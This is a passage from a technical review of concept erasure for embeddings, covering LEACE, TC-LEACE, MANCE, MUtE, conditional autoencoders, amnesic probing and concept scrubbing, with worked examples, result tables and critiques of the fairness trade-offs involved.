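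The benefit is mostly for people who train linear classifiers. A neural network lost only 0.021 after LEACE and 0.015 after TC-LEACE. Neither edit protects much against a nonlinear attacker, which kept about 73% of its advantage over guessing within each diagnosis after either one.

The claim that TC-LEACE leaks no more than LEACE is also weaker than the main result suggests. The team allowed a margin of 0.0785, based on how much the score varied when they shuffled the tube labels. With two other networks, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, TC-LEACE raised the AUROC within each diagnosis by 0.025 and 0.023. Both increases are statistically detectable but fall within that margin.

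A shortage of data explains some of this. Only 170 images show a tube without a pneumothorax, and after the split about 100 of them were available to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. In a later exploratory analysis, the team fitted each edit on the same embeddings the hospital would release. The neural network's AUROC within each diagnosis was then 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE, and logistic regression was close to chance after TC-LEACE. A hospital that knows the tube status of every patient in a fixed release could fit the edit this way, but one that keeps adding patients could not.

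### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

One pair of labels from one hospital is weak evidence, so the team repeated the test on the 85 CelebA pairs described earlier, using one attribute as the task and the other as the secret. The size of β ranged from zero to 0.684, with the largest value for smiling and high cheekbones.

After LEACE, the best attackers given the task label had average AUROCs of 0.860 to 0.900 across the four image networks. Between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained, almost all of it nonlinear. On CLIP embeddings, logistic regression given the task label reached only 0.579, compared with 0.900 for the best attacker. It reached 0.619 on the third of attribute-task pairs with the strongest associations, which is consistent with the proof that stronger correlation forces more linear leakage to remain.

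Most of the pairs were only weakly associated, and for these, leakage measured overall was close to leakage measured within labels. The two measurements differed by about 0.003 on average, and by 0.008 to 0.010 in the most strongly associated third of pairs.

The team had also predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce the part of the task loss that comes from comparing images with different attribute values. That part fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007. The p-values for the four networks were 0.014–0.039, but rose to 0.056–0.109 after correction for twelve tests, so the hypothesis failed the significance test. The bootstrap behind those p-values also had a problem, since only 356 of its 1,000 resamples met the team's rules on group size.

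The failure doesn't count strongly against the theory, which predicts no benefit for weakly associated pairs. In the top third, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss from LEACE. In the bottom third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes up to two directions instead of one. The result for the top third needs confirmation because the team did not test it as a separate hypothesis. A formula based on β and the unedited embeddings estimated the loss from LEACE to within about 0.003 on average, and a hospital could use it to decide whether the conditional version is worth fitting.

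### How subtracting group means can add leakage

*Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simpler edit for chest X-ray embeddings. The method uses regression to predict each embedding from attributes such as age, sex and race, then keeps only the part those attributes don't predict. For a single two-valued attribute, it subtracts each group's mean from that group's embeddings. On one set of embeddings, a linear classifier's AUROC for predicting sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507, but a nonlinear classifier might still be able to predict it.

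When He and colleagues applied this edit to their X-rays, a neural network that was given the diagnosis became better at detecting tubes. Its AUROC within each diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, from 0.814 to 0.880 with DINOv2, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP.

The ten patients show how this can happen. Take only the pneumothorax coordinate, which reveals nothing about tubes beyond the diagnosis. Its mean is 0.8 for patients with a tube and 0.2 for the others. Subtracting these means gives four different values:

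| Patients | Before | Group mean | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube and pneumothorax | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Pneumothorax only | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Tube only | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

After the edit, each value identifies both the diagnosis and whether the patient has a tube. The group means had differed only because pneumothorax was more common among patients with a tube. The edit removed that difference by shifting each patient's value according to tube status, which added tube status to a coordinate that had encoded only the diagnosis. A linear classifier cannot recover tube status from this coordinate alone, because both groups average zero, but a nonlinear classifier can, and so can anyone who also knows the diagnosis.

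Weber and colleagues' method, like EleutherAI's label-based version of LEACE, uses the true attribute of every patient whose embedding it edits, so it can add information. TC-LEACE and ordinary LEACE do not have this weakness.

### Whether to remove the association at all

Using TC-LEACE assumes that the association between label and attribute is legitimate, while LEACE removes it from linear scores. Choosing between them is partly an ethical decision, and a harder one in admissions or hiring than in radiology.

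In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) object to removing all group information. If a representation of university applicants is independent of gender, so is every decision based on it. A rule that admits a fifth of all applicants must then admit a fifth of the women and a fifth of the men. If the women who applied are better qualified on average, this penalises them. A linear edit equalises only average linear scores, but it also pushes decisions towards equal admission rates.

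One study tested removing gender information on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. The researchers treated the real admissions scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then created biased scores by adding up to 2.5 points on average for men and subtracting as much for women. They trained models on the biased scores and admitted each model's top 20% of applicants. With ordinary text embeddings and the largest bias, the share of women admitted fell almost to zero. Making every feature uncorrelated with gender still left moderate bias, measured by how much an application's score changed when its gender cues were changed.

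Their alternative is to leave gender out from the start. A language model scored each application on 396 criteria developed with admissions staff, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. Gender was much harder to predict from these criterion scores (an AUROC of 0.617) than from the text embeddings (0.996). Models trained on the criterion scores admitted the classes that were the most gender-balanced and had the highest true scores, whatever the size of the added bias. But the test favours this method, because the criteria came from the same guide that staff had used to produce the true scores.

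Isley and colleagues acknowledge that a rubric does not remove all bias. If women do more public service and past scores undervalued women, a model may learn to give public service too little weight. They also note that knowing a patient's group can improve medical predictions, so excluding that information is not always right.

The same experiment shows the danger of TC-LEACE, which conditions on labels that may be biased. If the hospital's diagnoses are accurate, keeping their association with the attribute doesn't harm the task. But if a university fitted TC-LEACE to biased admissions decisions, the edit would preserve the link between gender and admission, including the part that came from prejudice. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) points out that a fairness rule used in training can only be checked against the training labels, even when they are biased.

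Biased labels can also make the accuracy gap between groups appear to shrink when it is growing. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) trained models to outline regions of images using labels with deliberate errors. On CelebA, when the error setting rose from 50% to 75%, the gap fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points measured against the faulty labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points measured against the correct ones.

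*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three reasons why a disease label may be linked to a group. The disease may be more common in that group, it may look different there, or doctors may label the group's images differently. Any of these can be fair or unfair, and the paper leaves that judgement to experts in the field.

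They also prove that removing group information can't improve accuracy if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, because anything a well-trained model would have used from that information is still useful at test time. Their results on five medical image datasets are consistent with this, though they removed the information while training the network instead of editing its vectors afterwards. When they trained on deliberately biased data and tested on unaltered data, removal helped mainly if the disease looked different in one group and the group was easy to identify from the images. A benchmark that splits one dataset at random therefore can't show whether removing the association was right.

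The ten patients could instead be ten job applicants, with x₁ marking men and x₂ marking a high rating from past managers. LEACE would hide a real difference if the men were better qualified, while TC-LEACE would preserve the managers' prejudice if they were prejudiced. The numbers are identical in both cases, so choosing the edit requires evidence about how the managers chose their ratings.

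## Information that survives a linear correction

Suppose an attribute divides a dataset into two equally common groups, and each representation is a single number. The numbers are normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but the variance is 1 in the first group and 9 in the second. Because the means are equal, the data are already linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. But the second group is three times as spread out, so guessing the second group whenever the absolute value is above 1.57 is right for 88% of the first group and 60% of the second, or about 74% overall.

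Differences in variance also cause leakage in real vectors. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, used LEACE to erase three attributes from the internal vectors of 13 language models: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the gender of a biography's subject, and whether a response is safe. A small neural network still beat always guessing the most common label by 13 points for sycophancy, 20 for gender and 22 for safety. They then deleted the two directions in which the groups' variances differed most. The network's advantage fell to 0.3 points for sycophancy, but only to 15 for gender and 12 for safety. So variance explains nearly all of the sycophancy leak and about a quarter of the gender leak, and the rest comes from more complicated differences between the groups.

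### Two linear classifiers in a row

An attacker doesn't have to use a deliberately nonlinear method to recover information that survives a linear correction. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, who introduced guardedness, also showed that an attribute can leak through the predictions of a linear classifier with more than two classes.

In the example, suppose a classifier with three classes computes the scores −x, 1.57 and x, which are all linear in x, and picks the class with the highest score. It picks the middle class if x lies between −1.57 and 1.57, and one of the outer classes otherwise. A second linear classifier that receives only the predicted class can predict "first group" for the middle class and "second group" for the outer two, and it will be right 74% of the time.

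Every classifier with several classes picks the highest score, which is a nonlinear step. With only two classes, there is a single cutoff, which identifies the group correctly at most 62% of the time here. Even 62% is better than guessing, which is possible because linear guardedness applies to convex losses, not accuracy. An occupation classifier with 28 classes has many more ways to separate a spread-out group from a compact one, so its predictions could reveal gender even when its inputs are linearly guarded.

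### Editing with the true label

Some edits hide an attribute from linear classifiers and make it easier for nonlinear ones to read. The label-based version of LEACE, which EleutherAI calls oracle LEACE, is one of them. It regresses x on the true attribute z and keeps what the regression does not explain:

r(x, z) = x − Σxz Σzz⁻¹ (z − E[z])

where Σzz is the covariance matrix of z. For a two-valued attribute that a share p of the inputs have, this simplifies to x + (p − z)(μ₁ − μ₀).

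Apart from a constant shift, this is the subtraction of group means that revealed every patient's tube status in the previous section. Ordinary LEACE cannot have that effect because, by the data processing inequality, no calculation on x alone can add information about z. EleutherAI suspects that oracle LEACE is most useful inside a frozen model, whose later layers cannot learn to use the traces it leaves.

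### Why one kernel does not protect against another

Kernel methods apply linear erasure to nonlinear features of x. With the features x and x², the two groups in the opening example have means (0,1) and (0,9), so a linear method can detect the difference. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two points that compares them on a list of such features without computing each one, so the list can be very long or even infinite.

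The correction protects only against differences that the chosen features express. Suppose x is 1 or −1 with equal probability in one group. In the other, x is 0 with probability 1/2, and √2 or −√2 with probability 1/4 each. In both groups, x averages 0 and x² averages 1, so an eraser with a quadratic kernel removes nothing. But x⁴ − 2x² equals −1 for every member of the first group and 0 for every member of the second, so a classifier with a fourth-degree kernel can always tell the groups apart.

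*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) tested the hypothesis that a single kernel captures everything a representation encodes about gender. Its edit protected against classifiers that used the same type of kernel, but other nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender, which contradicts the hypothesis.

### The limits of perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines the goal without reference to any type of classifier. An edit that turns x into x′ is perfect if x′ and z have zero mutual information:

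I(x′; z) = 0

Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only if the two are independent. The edit may use x but not z. The paper proves that a perfect edit can keep at most this much information about the original vector:

I(x′; x) ≤ H(x | z)

The right-hand side is the conditional entropy, meaning the uncertainty about x that remains for someone who knows the attribute.

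Since x′ depends on z only through x, I(x′; x) equals I(x′; x, z), which splits into I(x′; z) + I(x′; x | z). The first term is zero for a perfect edit, and the second equals H(x | z) − H(x | x′, z). A perfect edit therefore reaches the bound, H(x | z), exactly when x′ and z together determine x.

If four representations, for a female nurse, a female surgeon, a male nurse and a male surgeon, are equally common, they carry two bits of information, one of which is gender. Mapping both nurses to one vector and both surgeons to another erases gender and keeps the other bit, which is the most the bound allows.

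The paper derives an edit that reaches the bound under these conditions:

- There are finitely many possible representations.
- No representation occurs in more than one group, so x determines the attribute with certainty.
- The groups' distributions are permutations of each other, so each representation in one group has an equally common partner in every other group.

The last condition fails if half of the men are nurses but 90% of the women are. A perfect edit is still possible, but it has to use randomness. For example, it can give the surgeons' vector to a random four ninths of the female nurses, so that men and women are both split evenly between the two vectors. With equal numbers of men and women, this keeps 0.55 bits, while the bound is 0.73. In larger problems, finding the best random assignment is NP-hard, so the paper uses an approximation, and it searches for a good shared distribution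 without a guarantee of finding the best.

This requires knowing how probable each representation is in each group. Real vectors rarely repeat, so the team estimated the probabilities from samples, in 300 dimensions for GloVe and 3,072 for embeddings of online comments. On GloVe, the edit leaked less about gender than earlier methods did. But the version with a more elaborate search leaked slightly less than the simpler version, so at least one of the two was not perfect.

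The bound also covers only the amount of information kept, regardless of its content, so an edit can be optimal by this measure and still make the representation useless for the task. For example, mapping the female nurse and the male surgeon to one vector, and the other two people to another, also erases gender and keeps one bit, but that bit doesn't help predict occupation.

The LEACE paper conjectures that erasing an attribute against every nonlinear classifier is intractable in general. The perfect edits above do not refute this, because they assume the distributions are known, and the hard part is learning them from data.

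### Matching distributions and re-encoding the vectors

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* still deletes directions with an orthogonal projection, but chooses them so that the groups' whole distributions match. It compares distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the average similarity within the first group plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. If the similarity of two numbers a and b is exp(−(a − b)²/2), the discrepancy in the opening example is 0.577 + 0.229 − 0.603, or about 0.2, even though the groups have the same mean. With this type of similarity function, the discrepancy between two populations is zero only if their distributions are identical.

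Gradient descent adjusts which directions are kept until the discrepancy is small, and a final step rounds the result to an exact projection. The method works better if LEACE removes the differences in means first. On BERT representations of biographies, keeping 150 of the 768 dimensions lowered a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the majority gender. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

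That large loss is partly due to the choice of edit. A projection can only keep a direction or delete it. The opening example has only one direction, so a projection would have to delete everything.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes a method, Obliviator, that replaces the vectors instead. In each round, it trains a neural network to re-encode the vectors so that the new ones depend strongly on the old ones and weakly on the attribute, using kernels to measure both kinds of dependence. It then selects combinations of kernel features by the same two criteria and passes them to the next round. If task labels are available, it can also favour dependence on them.

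A network with too little training may not carry over the useful features. Training it first without the penalty on the attribute can help, but too much of this initial training produces vectors so irregular that the smooth functions Obliviator uses to detect the attribute no longer constrain them well. Avitan and colleagues note that the output can have a different number of dimensions from the input, so it may not fit back into the model that produced the vectors.

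### MANCE

MANCE keeps the vectors in their original space and moves them in many small steps. Avitan and colleagues assume that real vectors lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, called a manifold. They expect an edit to do less collateral damage if it moves vectors along that surface, and they use neighbouring vectors to estimate which way the surface runs. The algorithm is:

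1. Train a neural network to predict the attribute from the current vectors. Train a new one every eighth round.
2. For each vector x, find its nearest neighbours among the original, unedited vectors. Principal component analysis of the neighbours gives the main local directions v₁, …, vᵣ and their singular values σ₁, …, σᵣ, which measure how far the neighbours spread along each direction.
3. Compute the gradient of the network's output at x, which is the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. Scale it to length 1 and call it u.
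4. Keep only the part of u that lies along the local directions, giving more weight to those with more spread: d = Σ σᵢ(u·vᵢ)vᵢ. Scale d to length 1.
5. Replace x with x − λ(d·x)d. Choose λ so that x moves a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours, but never let λ exceed 64.
6. Repeat for 60 rounds.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and deletes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most.

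The paper describes step 5 as reducing the component of x along d, but at the average λ in the experiments, 29, the step reverses that component and makes it 28 times as large. With λ = 1 it would delete the component. The move is still short, because λ is large only when the component is small. The step is also the same whether the gradient points towards one group or the other, because d appears twice in the formula and its sign cancels. If MANCE works, it must be for some reason other than shrinking the attribute's component.

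The edit is also slower than LEACE, taking about eight minutes to fit and apply in a test where LEACE took four seconds. Each new input requires a search through the original vectors, so whoever runs the edit has to keep the unedited data.

### MANCE in 119 settings

Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE on 119 combinations of data, attribute and controls. In 39 of these, they removed one of the three text attributes from one of the 13 language models. The control was profession when they removed gender, helpfulness when they removed safety, and answer preference when they removed sycophancy. The other 80 combinations used CLIP embeddings of celebrity photographs. They removed each of 40 facial attributes twice, once with the five most correlated attributes as controls and once with the five least correlated.

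Leakage here is the accuracy of a newly trained neural network minus the share of the most common label. To compare methods fairly, the team limited how far accuracy on the controls could fall and averaged each method's leakage only over the settings where it stayed within that limit. The table gives the results for text, in percentage points.

| Method | Leakage, limit of 1 point | Settings within limit | Leakage, limit of 5 points | Settings within limit |
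|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 18.6 | 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 38 | 13.7 | 39 |
| *Shielded Representations* | 9.5 | 37 | 9.4 | 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 39 | 4.0 | 39 |
| MANCE++ without local directions | 5.7 | 20 | 10.0 | 32 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 | 0.0 | 38 |

With the 5-point limit, MANCE++ lowered control accuracy by an average of 1.4 points when it removed gender, 0.4 when it removed sycophancy and not at all when it removed safety. On the photographs, with a 1-point limit, it left 0.7 points of leakage when the controls were weakly correlated with the attribute, and stayed within the limit for 39 of the 40 attributes. When the controls were strongly correlated, it stayed within the limit for only 19.

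These figures probably overstate how complete the erasure was. The team scored every round on the test data and reported the round whose leakage was closest to zero, so methods that run for many rounds have more chances to get a good score by luck. For the photographs, each test set had only 300 images, so the results have an error of about 3 points in either direction.

The attacker was also weaker than the networks MANCE used to find the attribute. It had 128 hidden units and at most 200 training steps, while theirs had 512 units and 800 steps. On Gemma-3-12B, the attacker's accuracy at predicting gender after LEACE was 53.9%, exactly the majority share, but it rose to 60.6% when the team deleted two more directions. Deleting directions cannot add information, so the attacker must have missed information that was already there. After MANCE++, accuracy at predicting gender equalled the majority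 share to three decimal places in 11 of the 13 models. A network that had learned something from noise would usually score slightly above or below that share, so many of these attackers had probably just learned to predict the same gender for everyone.

The result without local directions is the main evidence for the manifold assumption, but that comparison removed the restriction on direction and also replaced each vector's own λ with a single value of 29.31. Vectors with a large component along the gradient then take much longer steps than MANCE would allow, which could cause the extra damage by itself. The figures for Obliviator are also uncertain, because one table in the paper has it within the 1-point limit in all 39 text settings and another in only 13.

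### A separate map for each group

Dividing every number in the second group by 3 fixes the opening example. Both groups then follow the same bell curve, so no classifier of any kind can beat guessing, and the numbers within each group keep their order. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends this to many dimensions. A classifier first predicts each vector's group. MUtE then rotates all the vectors and transforms each coordinate according to its rank within the predicted group, so that the median becomes 0 and the coordinate as a whole follows a standard bell curve. It repeats both steps until the groups match.

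Each group's map is invertible, so x′ and the group together determine x, as the bound on perfect erasure requires. The first round mostly shifts each group's centre to the origin. This should pair vectors that differ by roughly the same shift, and makes the edit less likely to pair vectors for nurses with vectors for surgeons.

MUtE's weak point is its classifier. If it had to use the 74% rule from the opening example, it would divide every number beyond ±1.57 by 3 and leave the others alone, whichever group they came from. An attacker could then guess "first group" whenever the absolute value was below 0.70 and be right 65% of the time, so the correction would give some protection but be far from perfect.

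Saillenfest proves that such errors add a penalty in every round, which rules out exact convergence. The theory avoids this problem by assuming a classifier that never errs. But it also assumes that every group can produce every possible vector, which would make an error-free classifier impossible.

On BERT biographies, MUtE reduced accuracy in predicting gender to about the share of the majority gender, while accuracy in predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 70.2%. The gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.164 to 0.091. MUtE did less well on tweets, where it removed the writer's dialect. Accuracy in predicting sentiment fell from 75.8% to 71.0%, whereas two older neural erasers, FaRM and KRaM, both kept it at about 73%.

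Applying one group's map and then the inverse of the other's turns a man's vector into a woman's. Saillenfest did this with the true gender labels and decoded the results into text. The gender words matched the new gender 85% of the time, compared with 46% after a simple shift by the difference in means. But other details changed too. In one example, a man with a PhD from the University of South Carolina was decoded as a woman with a PhD from "Eric University in Pennsylvania", and the first degree was changed to one from South Carolina. The decoder makes errors of its own, so the edit may not have caused all of these changes. Even so, text decoded from the edited vectors scored 33 out of 100 on BLEU, which measured its overlap with a correct rewrite, while text decoded from the vector of that rewrite scored 79.

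### The conditional autoencoder

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train a neural network to find the pairing. An encoder e turns x into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder d reconstructs x from the code and the true attribute. Training minimises

‖x − d(e(x), z)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), z)

The second term, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is a kernel measure of dependence that is zero only if the code and the attribute are independent. The decoder receives the attribute separately, so the encoder can leave it out of the code without making the reconstruction worse. The code is the edited representation and can be computed for a new input without the attribute.

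If the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute, the code keeps H(x | z) bits, the most any perfect edit can keep. Simai and colleagues assume that the attribute and some independent remainder together generate x. Gender and profession violate this assumption because they are not independent. In a simulation, the team made an attribute depend more and more on one of three hidden quantities. A probe on the code stayed at chance throughout. The code gradually lost the quantity tied to the attribute and kept the other two, which is about the best possible result.

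In practice, training achieves neither perfect reconstruction nor perfect independence. For imperfect reconstruction, Simai and colleagues prove that a small error loses little of the remainder, provided that recovering the remainder from x does not magnify errors too much. They have no matching result for imperfect independence, so nothing limits how much a code with a small but nonzero HSIC can leak. One of their own proofs shows why the size of HSIC is a poor guide to leakage. Multiplying every code by a number close to zero pushes HSIC towards zero but leaves the mutual information unchanged, because the scaling can be reversed. To prevent this particular failure, they rescale each code to length 1 before measuring HSIC.

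Their experiments preserve task performance better than any others so far. The table compares methods on BERT representations of biographies, where the majority gender makes up about 54% of the sample. The figures for Obliviator come from Simai and colleagues' own runs.

| Method | Accuracy at gender (%) | Accuracy at professions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
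| Obliviator, without task labels | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator, with task labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| MUtE | near the majority share | 70.2 |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56 | about 74 |

The papers used different attackers, so small differences between the rows mean little. The lead over Obliviator also appeared with GPT-2, DeepSeek and LLaMA vectors, but with LLaMA the attacker still reached about 63% on gender. Simai and colleagues trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should, although they scored Obliviator the same way.

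### What a failed attack is worth

Simai and colleagues used stronger attackers than most papers in this area. Their networks had five hidden layers, while earlier studies often used a single hidden layer of 100 units. They trained each network three times and kept the highest accuracy. The autoencoder also had no probe during fitting, so unlike MANCE it could not simply learn to defeat one kind of network.

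Even these attackers can miss information that is still present. In another experiment, the team edited vectors from the language model Qwen2.5-7B to change whether a text registers as toxic. One of the edits, MiMiC, matches the means and covariances of the two groups, which would remove the difference in variance in the opening example. It is also invertible, so it destroys no information. New probes predicted toxicity with 86.8% accuracy from the unedited vectors and 71.3% from the edited ones, where chance is 50%. When the team reversed the edit and trained probes again, accuracy rose to 84.9%. The edited vectors therefore still contained information worth at least 13 percentage points of accuracy that the probes had missed, and an attacker with a copy of the edit could recover it.

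The autoencoder compresses each vector into a smaller code, so a probe cannot exactly undo its edit. Probes predicted toxicity from its output with 77.1% accuracy. A text's topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so an edit would also have to remove information about the topic to bring probe accuracy much below that.

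## Applying corrections inside a working language model

A language model passes each word's vector through a stack of layers, and an edit at one layer changes what every later layer receives. These layers are nonlinear, so linear guardedness does not stop them from using the attribute. For example, LEACE does not change the two groups from the previous section, which both have a mean of 0 but have variances of 1 and 9. If the next layer replaces negative numbers with zero, as many networks do, the group means become 0.40 and 1.20, and a linear classifier can then predict the attribute.

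Later layers can also recover a deleted attribute from other words. Deleting part of speech makes each word's vector uncorrelated with that word's own tag, but not with the tags of its neighbours, and attention layers move information between words.

The later layers keep the weights they learned on unedited vectors. An edit can therefore harm the output by producing vectors unlike any the layers were trained on, even if it removes no information they use. This is why the range of the projection matters in a frozen model, as it did for SPLINCE.

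### Amnesic probing

A probe can show that a vector contains an attribute, but not that the model uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed deleting the attribute and watching the model's behaviour:

1. Train a probe to confirm that the attribute is readable.
2. Delete the attribute with INLP, pass the edited vectors to the rest of the model, and measure how well it predicts words.
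3. Delete the same number of random directions. The attribute matters only if deleting it does more harm than this.
4. Give the correct attribute values back as extra inputs and fine-tune what follows. If accuracy doesn't recover, the edit removed something else as well.

In the main test, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before any edits to its last layer. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing, but deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%. Deleting information about named-entity labels, such as whether a word is part of a person's name, lowered it to 83.1%, while a random deletion lowered it to 92.6%. Across six attributes, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of deletion.

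When the word was masked, removing part-of-speech information from BERT's representations lowered its accuracy by 74 percentage points on conjunctions but only 9 on nouns. BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "final" instead of "a".

The deletion step is weak because INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to remove each word's syntactic role, and deleting 738 random dimensions was almost as destructive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with edits that delete at most one direction per tag. The table gives word-prediction accuracy as a percentage.

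| Edit | Syntactic role | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random, same size as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean Projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random, same size as LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

INLP did less harm than its random control for two of the three attributes, so those results don't show whether BERT uses those two attributes. Mean Projection and LEACE passed the random-control test for all three attributes.

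The results of Mean Projection and LEACE differ by up to 7 points, although both edits delete the directions in which the tags' average vectors differ. Both therefore leave the same information in the vectors, so the gap must come from where each edit moves them. Some of Mean Projection's effect evidently comes from moving the vectors, and the same may be true of LEACE.

Restoring the tags raised accuracy to about 97% after either edit, above the original 94.1%. This recovery test is lenient because it also trains part of the model. Elazar and colleagues found that adding tags to unedited vectors and fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

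### Which layer uses part of speech?

Applying the same test while editing one layer at a time can locate where a model uses an attribute. In 2023, *LEACE* replicated the test on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP deleted 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE deleted 17 and had only a mild effect up to layer 8, with its largest effect at layer 11.

In the original study, INLP also pointed to layer 11, where it caused a drop 41 points larger than the random control did. Elazar and colleagues used a control that deleted as many dimensions as INLP. The replication's control deleted only 18 dimensions while INLP deleted 360, so INLP's peak at layer 6 may just mark the layer where BERT is harmed most by losing that many dimensions. The most important layers for part of speech also depend on the input. When the original study hid the word from BERT, they were around layer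 3 and layer 12.

When deleting an attribute at an early layer has a small effect, the result is hard to interpret because later layers can rebuild the attribute. Elazar and colleagues deleted part of speech at one layer and trained new probes on the layers after it. When the word was visible, deletion at any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while deletion at higher layers lowered it by 17 to 46 points. So when LEACE has little effect at layer 4, BERT may not depend on part of speech there, or it may have recovered it by layer 8.

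However, later layers do not always rebuild the deleted information. When the word was hidden, probes on later layers had 33% to 42% accuracy after deletion at layer 2, close to the 32% from always guessing the most common tag.

### Concept scrubbing

To prevent rebuilding, *LEACE* deletes the attribute at every layer, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing. INLP cannot do this, because deleting hundreds of dimensions at each layer reduces the output to gibberish. The algorithm is:

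1. Convert a sample of text into the vectors that enter the first layer.
2. Fit LEACE to these vectors and their tags, and save the edit.
3. Apply the edit, then run the layer on the edited vectors.
4. Treat the output as the input to the next layer, and repeat from step 2 until the last layer.

The order in which the edits are fitted matters because each edit changes the data for the next one. Fitting every edit on the unedited model gives a second edit, P₂, that satisfies P₂Σ = 0, where Σ is the covariance between the tags and the vectors that normally reach layer 2. Once the first edit is running, different vectors reach layer 2 with a different covariance Σ′, and P₂Σ′ need not be zero.

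Fitting the corrections in order, one layer at a time, took up to 500 gigabytes of storage when the vectors for every word were kept between steps. Recomputing the vectors from the start at each step avoids this storage, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

The experiment scrubbed part of speech from seven language models, using about four million tokens (words or word pieces) to fit the edits and as many to test them. The table shows the loss for four of the models in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

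| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random deletion | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* concludes that the models rely heavily on part of speech, and that using SAL alone would have exaggerated this reliance. On LLaMA 7B, SAL raised the loss by 2.55 bits and LEACE by 1.04, though both aim to delete the same linear information. The increase therefore depends heavily on the edit and cannot measure how much the model uses the attribute.

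The last row suggests that LEACE also exaggerates the effect of removing part-of-speech information. This row gives the loss from predicting each token by its overall frequency, ignoring context. A model that had lost only its knowledge of parts of speech should do better than that, but SAL was worse than this baseline on all seven models, and LEACE was worse on three of the four Pythia models. Some of the loss must come from frozen layers failing on unfamiliar vectors. The random deletions don't control for this, because random directions carry so little of the variance.

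Both model families are from 2023, so these results are now dated. The 2026 experiments below mostly use Qwen2.5, a family from 2024, and are meant to control a model's behaviour rather than measure what information it uses.

### Steering, erasing and switching

People often steer a language model by adding a fixed vector to its representations, such as a multiple of the difference between the mean representations of polite and rude text. Adding the same vector to every input's representation cannot erase anything, because adding a constant does not change a covariance. *Representation Surgery* (2024) shows that if the edit may change only one group's vectors, the smallest affine edit that gives both groups the same mean adds the difference in means to each of that group's vectors. But the system then has to know which inputs belong to that group.

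The equivalence that Gaintseva and colleagues proved between steering and LEACE concerns a different operation, which subtracts each vector's own component along the difference in means. Their paper goes on to replace one concept with another. Let g₁ be the covariance of x with the source concept z₁, and g₂ its covariance with the target concept z₂. Their edit, MidSteer, is

r(x) = x + (g₂ − g₁) · (g₁ᵀΣxx⁻¹(x − μ)) / (g₁ᵀΣxx⁻¹g₁)

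The theorem says that among affine edits satisfying

Cov(r(x), z₁) = Cov(x, z₂)

this one has the smallest mean squared change. It assumes finite variances, concept directions in which the data actually vary, and a g₁ that is not zero. The fraction is the score that LEACE uses to measure the source concept. LEACE moves each vector along −g₁ by that amount, and MidSteer moves it along g₂ − g₁. If g₂ is zero, the two edits are the same.

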